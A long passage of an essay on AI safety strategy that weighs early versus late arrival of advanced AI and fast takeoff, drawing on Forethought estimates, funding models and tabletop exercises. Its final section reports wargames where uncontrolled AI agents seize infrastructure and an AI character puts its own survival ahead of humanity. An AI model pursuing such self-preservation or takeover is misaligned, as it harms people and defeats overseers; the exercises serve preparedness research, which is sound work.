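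The replies to Nesov concern who would direct those AI researchers. Jurkovic answered that AI workers will pursue a line of research only if the company's leaders, or AI systems those leaders trust, choose it. Anyone hoping to hand work over should therefore try to make that work credible to the companies and get into a position to supervise AI researchers. John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter little, because at least one company would probably keep selling access to nearly the best models, which outside researchers could use. Lucas Teixeira objected that once AI can automate research, companies will keep more of their chips for their own projects. Outsiders could still make progress, but too slowly to matter if the companies' AI was advancing much faster.

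Fast takeoff strengthens Teixeira's objection. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, pointed out that a model ninety days behind the best might then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. Fast takeoff also leaves fewer months for AI to complete a half-finished theory and for people to check the result. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that early arrival reduces the value of such research about tenfold, because researchers could spend the same hours on monitoring existing systems or on policy, and because an incomplete theory might point AI researchers in the wrong direction.

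Nesov shows that long-term work can keep some value when AI arrives early, but not that it is worth more than work people could use at once. His argument is strongest if AI then advances slowly enough for outside researchers to use it. The argument also supports some kinds of long-term work more than others. A clear statement of a problem, or a way of testing whether a proposed solution is right, would help AIs doing research more than another year of routine results that they could quickly reproduce.

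### What more years would bring

A movement, a research field or an endowment can grow a great deal in ten years. The effective altruism community, a network of people trying to do as much good as possible, supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. Forethought estimates that the community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would be two to six times as large. Ord thought in 2014 that an hour spent building a movement might lead to a hundred hours of work later. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2026.

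The argument from neglect is also weaker if work on a problem attracts more work. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes it does, so a 1% increase in total effort today is still a 1% increase whenever the solution is needed. If each doubling of effort has equal returns, that 1% adds the same chance of success in 2045 as in 2028, and early arrival gets no extra weight for having fewer people working on the problem. Both of his models were deliberately extreme. With researchers' median guesses from 2015, the model without this growth favored work on early arrival by about three to one, while the model with it favored work on later arrival by about three to two.

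Understanding of the risks may also grow. Forethought observes that researchers have analysed some possible dangers, including AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years. With another decade, they might find much better ways to prevent them. Delaney notes that many people who work on AI safety are young and will have more influence in 2035 than they do now. He adds that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to listen to calls for AI regulation has another reason to plan for later years.

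Extra people cannot always make up for lost time, because in some research each stage depends on the one before. Ord compared this to building a skyscraper, where the tenth floor can't go up before the ninth however many workers are available. He wasn't sure how many years such research needs, and noted that examples from business seldom ran beyond a couple of years. International agreements may need longer. According to *Have we already lost?*, several programmes meant to solve large parts of the alignment problem have not paid off in a big way so far. They may need more time, but it's also possible that more time wouldn't help.

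Fast takeoff makes money and slow-growing institutions less useful in worlds where AI arrives early. Funders who hoped to hire human-level AI workers might have only a few weeks before more powerful systems overtook those workers. A treaty that takes eight years to negotiate can't be ready for an early transition, whether takeoff is fast or slow. But if AI arrives late, a fast takeoff makes the treaty more valuable, because countries would have no time to negotiate one once takeoff began.

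### How good the future would be without a takeover

MacAskill and his co-author Mia Taylor, who wrote the Forethought note, think people who compare early and late arrival usually leave something out. Preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. They therefore separate two ways of doing good:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without one

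value of improving the future = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover

Cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point may do less good in an early world than in a later one, in large part because of fast takeoff. If AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in a few months, one company or government could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A handful of people might then control nearly all the world's resources, or hastily set the values of powerful AI systems.

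Forethought's reason for expecting early transitions to be fast adds to the argument about training requirements. AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or the production of more chips. Software improves fastest and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff could come from software improvements alone. A later takeoff would depend more on chip factories, which take time to build.

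Late arrival also has drawbacks. China would be more likely to lead, and MacAskill and Taylor think a Chinese lead would make extreme concentration of power more likely. The world would also spend more years exposed to engineered pandemics and war between great powers before superintelligence could help prevent them. Weighing all this, MacAskill and Taylor guess that avoiding takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research were fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and that 2045 would be worse than 2035.

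They consider the ranking tentative and say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the early futures first. The estimate for 2045 also depends heavily on their view of China. Someone who thought power would be just as concentrated under American leadership would have less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045. The equations are more dependable than the numbers, and they show that a large reduction in risk can be worth less than a smaller one in a world with better prospects.

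### Why the link with fast takeoff does not settle the priority

Fewer useful contributions are available in a fast takeoff, so each one matters more. But many contributions also become less useful, because people have fewer chances to learn from mistakes and less time to use AI labour, and because trusted AI systems soon fall behind the ones they are meant to monitor.

Which effect is larger depends on the work. Suppose a fast takeoff leaves a problem with a third of the total effort it would otherwise get, so that each useful contribution counts for three times as much. A good monitoring system that a company already has might lose only a fifth of its usefulness, and so be worth 2.4 times as much as in a slow takeoff (3 × 0.8). Research that depends on studying several generations of AI might lose three-quarters of its usefulness, and so be worth only 0.75 times as much (3 × 0.25). A law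 that takes two years to come into force would be worth nothing if work on it began at the start of a one-year takeoff.

Early arrival doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. In most runs of the AI Futures Model where AI arrived early, progress did not accelerate sharply. Worlds where AI arrives early but advances slowly may offer the most leverage, since few people have prepared for them but there would be time to run experiments, correct mistakes and use AI labour. A planner who gives early arrival extra weight should therefore put some of the extra effort into work that is useful only if takeoff is slow, such as preparing to use AI labour for safety research.

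The link between early arrival and fast takeoff helps planners choose among early preparations. It doesn't show whether early worlds as a whole deserve more effort than late ones, because that depends on how much of the available work would remain useful through a short takeoff.

### Researchers, funders and students

People with the same forecast can have good reasons to prepare for different dates. A researcher who already understands the systems and can start tomorrow can do a lot before the end of 2027. Forethought finds it plausible that such people, and policymakers in a similar position, could reduce takeover risk enough in an early world to outweigh its poorer prospects. Delaney likewise thinks staff at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very early dates. Greenblatt's advice to "most people" is closer to this view than it sounds, because he means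 most of the available labour weighted by its quality, and experienced researchers make up much of that.

Funders are in a different position because money is hard to spend well quickly. Forethought doubts that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, because there would be little time to start organisations or train staff. It advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035, in which there would be more organisations to support and probably more time to hire AI workers.

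Forethought based that advice on leverage alone, deliberately leaving aside how likely each date is. The advice also dates from January 2026, before METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Suppose a funder now thinks arrival around 2027 is two and a half times as likely as arrival in the mid-2030s. Spending aimed at the later date is then better only if it has more than two and a half times the leverage. It may still have that much for the last billion dollars, but probably not for the first few million, which could pay for more computing or staff at existing teams.

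Funders who focus on a later date may also need to spend early, because a research centre meant to be strong in 2035 may need its first grant now. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues in its subtitle that funders should probably be spending more already.

Students have the strongest reason to prepare for later dates, since a four-year degree begun in 2027 ends in 2031. Delaney advises secondary-school pupils to focus on longer timelines even if they expect AI as soon as everyone else does. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI comes first. The other half of the time, a student would do better with something quicker, such as joining an existing research team. A fast takeoff makes the choice matter more, because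 a student still in training when it begins may have no time to contribute before it ends.

A government employs enough people to prepare for several dates at once. In an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that governments should hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. He worries that ministers who hear that the date is uncertain will choose whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

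How much weight to give early arrival depends on the purpose of the work as well as who does it. Forethought tentatively recommends planning for arrival around 2045 for work that aims to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover. Such work is useful only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely when AI arrives late and takeoff is slow. Greenblatt finds this the most appealing argument against his position, but he doubts that a large share of effort should go to such work or that it has more leverage in later worlds.

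Forethought's recommendation may be too broad. It regards extreme concentration of power as the main threat to the value of the future if AI arrives early. Someone trying to stop a company's leaders from using AI to seize control of a country could therefore have more useful work to do if AI arrives early and then advances fast, even though takeover by AI is also more likely in that world. Someone who wants to improve public debate over decades can offer much less by 2028, so they have more reason to follow the recommendation.

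## Calculations of how to divide effort across scenarios

An example with invented numbers shows when the link between early arrival and fast takeoff changes a plan and when it doesn't. Suppose advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and takeoff has a 40% chance of being fast. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If 70% of early worlds are fast, the chance of both is 21%. Suppose also that lead time is 2 years if AI arrives early and 10 years if it arrives late, and that a fast takeoff lasts six months and a slow one four years.

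| World | Total time | Probability without the link | Probability with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 2.5 years | 12% | 21% |
| Early and slow | 6 years | 18% | 9% |
| Late and fast | 10.5 years | 28% | 19% |
| Late and slow | 14 years | 42% | 51% |

The link leaves the overall chances of early arrival and fast takeoff unchanged, so the average total time is 10.2 years in both columns. A planner who valued every year equally could ignore the link, but it matters when some years are worth more than others, for instance because a project achieves nothing until it is complete.

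A project that needs four years of work, before or during takeoff, fails only if AI arrives early and takeoff is fast. The link between early arrival and fast takeoff raises its chance of failure from 12% to 21%. A project that needs seven years fails whenever AI arrives early, so its chance of failure is 30% with or without the link. One that needs eleven years succeeds only if AI arrives late and takeoff is slow, and the link lowers its chance of failure from 58% to 49%. A crisis team that can't start until takeoff begins, and then needs a year, fails in every fast takeoff. Its chance of failure stays at 40%, because the link changes when fast takeoffs tend to happen but not how common they are.

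The effect is small when returns diminish gradually. If each doubling of the available time adds the same chance of success, the four worlds together are worth as much as a guaranteed 9.0 years without the link and 8.6 years with it.

Leverage can make a bigger difference. Let leverage be 1 in the early-and-slow world and L in the early-and-fast world, and let q be the share of early worlds in which takeoff is fast. Then

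weight of early worlds = 0.3 × [1 + q × (L − 1)]

If L is 3, the link raises the weight from 0.54 to 0.72. If L is 0.3, the link lowers it from 0.216 to 0.153. If L is 1, the weight stays at 0.3. The link therefore increases the weight on early worlds only for work that does more good there when takeoff is fast. In the earlier illustration, L was 2.4 for a company's existing monitoring system and 0.75 for research that depends on studying several generations of AI, so the link would raise the weight for the monitoring system and lower it for the research.

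To turn these weights into shares, a planner must also weigh the late worlds. If a fast takeoff has the same effect on leverage whenever AI arrives, early worlds have 30% of the total weight without the link, and with the link they have 40% if L is 3 and 21% if L is 0.3.

The AI Futures Model suggests a somewhat weaker link than the one in this example. Sharp acceleration occurs in 17% of all its runs and 35% of those with early arrival. With these shares as q, the link raises the weight of early worlds by 27% if L is 3 and lowers it by 14% if L is 0.3.

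### When people will make the important decisions

Published calculations mostly compare dates and leave out takeoff speed. In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin, who works on American AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that planners should ask when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the future, rather than when AI will reach some milestone. Levin thinks people will make important decisions in the years before and after any milestone, and have probably made some already.

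Levin gives each period a share of the total importance, multiplies it by leverage, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The result is a distribution of "decision importance, adjusted for leverage":

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
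| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The importance figures come from a conversation with Greenblatt. Levin took the leverage figures from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and warns that they may be totally wrong. The result depends largely on these leverage figures. If leverage before 2029 were 2 instead of 3, the adjusted share for that period would be 34%, and if it were 5, the share would be 56%.

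Levin applies the method to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful until 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan around a single date, the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the value. With Greenblatt's importance figures, the degree is slightly better, scoring 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 points against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for going straight to work.

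Tripling the value of work before 2029 raises the score for going straight to work to 90, while the degree still scores 63. The degree is the worse choice whenever leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times leverage in the next eight years. The advice to skip it would therefore still hold if the multiplier were much too high, but the 44% figure would change.

Takeoff speed could affect this calculation by changing when the important decisions are made. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 but puts only 15% of decision importance before 2029, so he must expect much of what matters to come after automation. If takeoff were very short, more of the important decisions would probably fall close to the arrival of advanced AI, and the early periods would deserve more weight.

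Takeoff speed could also change the multiplier. Suppose leverage before 2029 is 4 if takeoff is slow and 2 if it is fast. If the two speeds are equally likely, the average is 3, as in Levin's table. If 80% of early takeoffs are fast, the average falls to 2.4 and the adjusted share drops from 44% to 38%.

### How much avoiding takeover is worth at different dates

A multiplier for leverage should also reflect how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor estimated this separately in their note for Forethought. They assumed nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best achievable one, and that reaching such a future requires avoiding several dangers. The table gives their estimates for full automation of AI research by the end of each year. Each row assumes that AI has not taken over and that people have avoided the dangers in the rows above.

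| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
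| Avoiding failures to reflect on values or to bargain over them | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Forethought's note gives 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 estimate, but the four factors multiply to 0.157. With that correction, avoiding takeover is worth 75% more in 2035 than in 2045 on Taylor's estimates, rather than the 93% more stated in the note. On MacAskill's estimates, it is worth 62% more. The correction does not change how the three dates rank.

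Avoiding takeover in 2035 is worth 31% more than avoiding it in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, and 56% more on MacAskill's. Reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point in a 2035 world therefore does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 or 1.6 points in a 2027 world. If Levin's multiplier of 3 covers only the reduction in risk, dividing it by these ratios leaves 1.9 to 2.3, which is still well above the 1.2 at which the master's degree stops being worthwhile.

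Taylor and MacAskill differ about fourfold on how good the future would be. This has little effect on the comparison between dates, which depends on ratios, but it matters more for choosing between kinds of work. On MacAskill's estimates, people would miss more than 90% of the achievable value even without a takeover, which leaves much more room to improve the future than Taylor's estimates do.

In the table, most of the difference between early and later futures comes from values, reflection and bargaining, although Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main factor that lowers the value of early futures. Moving from 2027 to 2035 improves Taylor's estimate by 5% through less concentration of power, 14% through better values and 10% through better reflection and bargaining. MacAskill's figures are 8%, 22% and 21%. Concentration of power also affects the values row, because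 a hundred people could control everything without meeting the definition in the first row. But Taylor calls the numbers in the last three rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last row.

Takeoff speed is not a separate input, though it influenced several of the guesses. Taylor's reasoning about concentration of power is detailed enough to test how much takeoff speed matters. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all other countries, and China a 10% chance. Taylor puts the probability of extreme concentration of power at 22% if the United States gains that advantage and about 50% if China does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, so the chance of avoiding extreme concentration is the 76% in the table.

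Taylor lowers the American risk from 22% in 2027 to 10% in 2035, partly because a slower takeoff gives some protection against coups. If AI arrived in 2027 but takeoff was slow enough to lower the risk to 10%, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration would rise to 86.5% and the final product to 0.239. The advantage of 2035 would then fall from 31% to 15%. So up to half of 2027's disadvantage in Taylor's estimates could come from the effect of fast takeoff on this row alone, rather than from the early date. The true share may be smaller, because Taylor also expects the world to be better prepared by 2035.

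### Older models of when to work

Ord's 2014 essay on timing has no formula, but it gives rough estimates. Ord guessed that specific research was worth less than a tenth of its later value, while work to enlarge the field or improve its direction might be worth ten times as much. If both guesses use the same baseline, they imply that an hour of recruiting was worth more than a hundred hours of research.

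That result depends on the number of years left. Ord thought that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If a movement grows by 20% a year, an hour spent recruiting now becomes about 95 hours of work after 25 years, but only 6 after ten years and 1.4 after two. With only two years left, most of the case for recruiting first disappears. Ord does not consider takeoff speed in the essay.

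Cotton-Barratt put similar considerations into two formulas the following year. They compare S, the problem of making AI safe if it arrives within 20 years, with L, the same problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years ahead. For the direct value of extra work,

value of work on S ÷ value of work on L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work the problem will receive before people need a solution. Chances of success rise with the logarithm of total work, so an extra hour adds an amount proportional to 1/r, which is why r(L) is on top. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3 in favor of early arrival.

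The other formula assumes that work on each problem attracts more work in proportion:

value of work on S ÷ value of work on L = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The variable h is the work people have already done. An extra hour increases that work by a larger percentage in scenarios where they have done less, and the percentage increase lasts until somebody needs the solution. Median guesses of 0.22 and 3 give a ratio of 0.66, which favors late arrival.

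The guesses behind these medians vary widely. In the formula for direct work, multiplying all the lowest guesses gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. The probabilities are also out of date. A ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance that AI arrives by 2035, given that it arrives by 2085. For someone who now thinks it equally likely to arrive before or after 2035, the ratio is 1, and the two formulas give 15 and 3. Both results favor working on early arrival, though the advantage is probably smaller than these figures, because researchers have done a great deal of work on early arrival since 2015, which lowers h(L)/h(S).

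Neither formula includes takeoff speed, but r could represent it, since a longer takeoff leaves more time for work. Cotton-Barratt notes that the calculation should use the average of 1/r for each problem. That average gives extra weight to the worlds with the least work, which are the early-and-fast ones. If people in the invented example do the same amount of work every year until takeoff ends, the last factor in the formula for direct work is 3.2 without the link and 4.2 with it. The link therefore makes work on early arrival about a third more valuable compared with work on late arrival.

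That result assumes work done now is as relevant in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. If it is only half as relevant, the factor is 2.9 with or without the link, because the loss of relevance cancels the gain from having fewer people working.

### How quickly to spend money

In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more elaborate model for the Center on Long-Term Risk. A single funder divides its money, M, between research, R, and influence over AI developers, I, and saves the rest. With Cook's best guesses for the main settings, the three amounts change each year as follows:

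change in M = return on M − spending on research − spending on influence

change in R = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in I = (spending on influence)^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling the year's research spending produces only 23% more new research. The factor c falls as more groups compete for influence. Influence also fades quickly, with a half-life of just under three years, perhaps because the companies that the funder has influence over fall behind. Research and influence combine into "preparedness", S, which determines the chance of success, Q, if AGI arrives at that moment:

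S = [γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

The setting γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ measures how easily research and influence can replace each other. S₀ and l set the position and steepness of an S-shaped curve. (The main statement of the model omits the "1 ÷" from the equation for Q, but a simplified version in the same appendix includes it.) A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success:

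U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and the last term discounts later success by 2% a year. In the results table, the funder should spend roughly the percentage before the brackets of its money each year from 2022 to 2030. The percentage in brackets is how much this improves U compared with spending a steady 4% a year.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
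|---|---|---|---|
| 25% ("easy") | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| 10% ("medium") | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| 4% ("hard") | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

The arrival date has the largest effect on how fast a funder should spend. The problem's difficulty also matters, but its effect depends on the date. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely to come by 2030, but for saving if AGI is likely to come later, because the funder can then wait until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

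According to Cook and Corlouer, a funder that expects advanced AI to arrive early should rarely save money for a late arrival. Saving makes sense, for example, when the chances of success are very low now but a few decades of preparation would raise them steeply, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. The pessimist's argument for planning around a late date therefore holds only occasionally in this model.

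The high spending rates depend on fixing each input at a single value. When Cook varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6% a year, and the best simple schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook considered these results preliminary because they used few samples. The original model also started with $4 billion for AI safety, an estimate based partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after the model came out.

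This is the only one of these published models that explicitly includes adjustment time. Users can add a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of its remaining money. Spending 10% over six months raised U by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The two cases differ in both time and money, so the results don't show how much the extra six months contributed. An alarm also made it worthwhile to spend more beforehand.

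But the main results don't include the alarm, and when it is turned on, it lasts equally long whether AGI comes early or late. A user who wants to include the link between AGI's arrival date and takeoff speed would have to shorten the alarm for early dates. The default returns to spending during the alarm are also very low, with an exponent of 0.05 for research. Cook and Corlouer suggest a higher value for anyone who expects a slow takeoff with capable AI assistants.

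Being wrong about when advanced AI will arrive can make a funder's spending much less effective. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) considers a funder who is unsure whether timelines are short or medium. Moving from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changing the spending plan to match, improves the outcome by 40%, while moving the other way improves it by 20%. In this model, a funder gains more from correcting timelines that were too long than from correcting ones that were too short.

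*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) gives a much simpler rule for hedging. A donor who knew that money would stop mattering in five years would give away 20% of it each year, and with ten years would give 10%. If both dates are equally likely, the donor can follow one plan with each half of the money. This means giving 15% a year for five years and then, if AI has not arrived, 5% a year for another five. With a spread of possible dates around a median of seven years, the donor in Dickens's model should give about 20% in the first year and less later.

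Dickens treats arrival as a single moment and lists slow takeoff as a possible extension. In the invented example, which allows for a slow takeoff, if money stays useful until takeoff ends, the donor should give 13.5% a year for the first two and a half years without the link and 15.4% with it. If money becomes useless as soon as takeoff starts, only lead time matters, and the donor should give 22% a year for the first two years with or without the link.

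### Saving money for takeoff

Some philanthropists may do better to save most of their money until takeoff is under way. In Forethought's conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors who take advanced AI seriously could plausibly multiply their investments 10 to 100 times, then pay for AI workers during takeoff instead of struggling to hire people. MacAskill worries that the argument might fail if learning to give well on a large scale takes years of experience that AI work can't shorten.

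*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might spend about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30 to 50%, mainly because other donors' money will grow too. A donor who gives a billion dollars now might provide half of a year's funding. If the donor waits until that billion has become ten, a hundred billion a year from other holders of AI shares may have become a trillion, and the donor's share would have fallen from 50% to about 1%.

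The expected return is a major source of disagreement. In a discussion below his model, Dickens assumed about 5% a year after inflation, while a reader thought 50 to 100% was reasonable for funds that specialise in AI. Over ten years, a dollar grows to $1.63 at 5% and to $58 at 50%. Dickens replied that a few years of exceptional returns are not evidence that more will follow, since other investors have seen them too.

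The length of takeoff matters as much as the return, because saved money is of little use if there is no time to spend it. In the invented example, suppose a saved dollar becomes $2 by an early takeoff and $10 by a late one, and the donor can use it only if takeoff is slow. The expected useful money is then $4.56 without the link between takeoff timing and speed, and $5.28 with it. The link strengthens the case for saving here because slow takeoffs happen mostly in late worlds, where the money has had longer to grow.

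A donor who is confident that AI will arrive early should draw the opposite conclusion. In early worlds alone, the link lowers the expected amount from $1.20 to $0.60, which is less than the dollar the donor saved.

### From weights to a division of effort

If returns in each world follow the logarithm of total effort, as in Cotton-Barratt's formulas, the best division of effort is proportional to each world's probability times its leverage. Leverage here has to mean how much good the same amount of effort would do in each world, ignoring how neglected that world is now. The table applies this rule to the invented example, with leverage of 1 in slow takeoffs and either 3 or 0.3 in fast ones.

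| World | Leverage 3, no link | Leverage 3, link | Leverage 0.3, no link | Leverage 0.3, link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 20% | 35% | 5% | 9% |
| Early and slow | 10% | 5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Late and fast | 47% | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| Late and slow | 23% | 28% | 58% | 71% |

The link between early arrival and fast takeoff can raise or lower the total effort for early arrival, but it shifts effort between fast and slow takeoffs in the same direction at either level of leverage. In early worlds, fast takeoff gets 75% more effort and slow takeoff gets half as much. In late worlds, effort moves from fast takeoff to slow. A planner who accepts the link can therefore shift preparations for early arrival towards measures that work in a short takeoff before deciding whether early arrival deserves more effort overall.

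Levin's 44% calls for more caution as a target for the whole field, because the multiplier of 3 partly reflects how few people would work on the problem if the important decisions came soon. The multiplier would shrink as more people prepared for that case. Levin suspects that the AI safety field already divides its effort in roughly the adjusted proportions. If so, early arrival may no longer offer the next person to join three times the leverage. Someone who controls only a small part of the total effort can add the most by working where existing effort falls furthest short of the share it should have.

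## What exercises and real emergencies show about acting with little warning

Whether a measure works in a short takeoff depends on how quickly officials and companies can understand a crisis, agree on a response and carry it out. Nobody has lived through one, so the evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis, and from real events that resembled a takeoff in some respects.

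### A cyberattack with no known culprit

The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of these exercises, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. A typical one takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen players spend two turns dealing with a crisis set twelve to eighteen months in the future. They often play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

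*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

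In the first turn, the best response depended on who the attacker was. If it was China, the players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a move against Taiwan. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and work with it in the same week. Some measures made sense in every case, such as hardening critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

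The players learned who was responsible a week into the scenario. Real attribution can take much longer, so the exercise probably understates this delay. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, the ransomware attack of May 2017, although its intelligence agencies had formed a view sooner.

In the second turn the players knew what they were fighting but lacked the means to fight it. They wanted to shut down particular machines rather than all of them, but they had no list of which ones to unplug and doubted that the government could organise a shutdown with the companies that make and operate them. They also wished they already had communications that the AI could not have compromised, backup systems for finance, food and health care, a back channel to Beijing, and a plan. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy infected machines, while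 others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and one run had a single official among twelve players. The gaps the players found are more reliable evidence than the choices they made, because whether Washington has a back channel to Beijing for this purpose can be checked, while two hours of role-play is weak evidence of what a president would do. Girven, who works on the programme at RAND, likewise describes its aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

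Beliefs about takeoff speed can change what officials recommend. Another report in the series, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI first and asks Washington for support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. A government that expects a fast takeoff may therefore drop the checks that could show that its forecast is wrong.

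Senior European officials struggled at an earlier stage, when deciding whether they faced a crisis at all. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-funded developer, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

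The officials had no agreed threshold for a national emergency, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help. The players were senior policymakers in those countries, so the finding about thresholds carries more weight than it would if they had been analysts.

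Exercises simulating biological attacks revealed similar needs. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 players faced a fictional AI-generated virus. The proposed capabilities included better early-warning systems and closer monitoring of the spread of dangerous abilities.

### Games that continue to superintelligence

In Robot Insurgency, only a week passes between the two turns. The AI Futures Project's exercise covers a whole takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence. According to the website of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, the exercise has run more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

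In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A dice roll decided the AI's values, and Adler's character ended up putting its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

The organisers set the pace in advance, so the exercise can show how people cope with a fast takeoff, but it is not evidence that takeoff will be fast. Other assumptions also affect the ending. A player who tried two variants reported that humans won easily when a capable American government led an international pause, but that the AIs won easily when China had the capable government instead. The player noted that China had much less leverage.

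Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s, covers a longer period. Its three main facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to twelve players. Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years, during which each team can take two policy actions and divide its research effort among AI projects.

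Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation when the companies were close to building the game's most advanced AI. The global stability score started at 7 out of 10 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and the side that was behind often attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In almost every game, the facilitators offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although games in which players paused development earlier often ended better.

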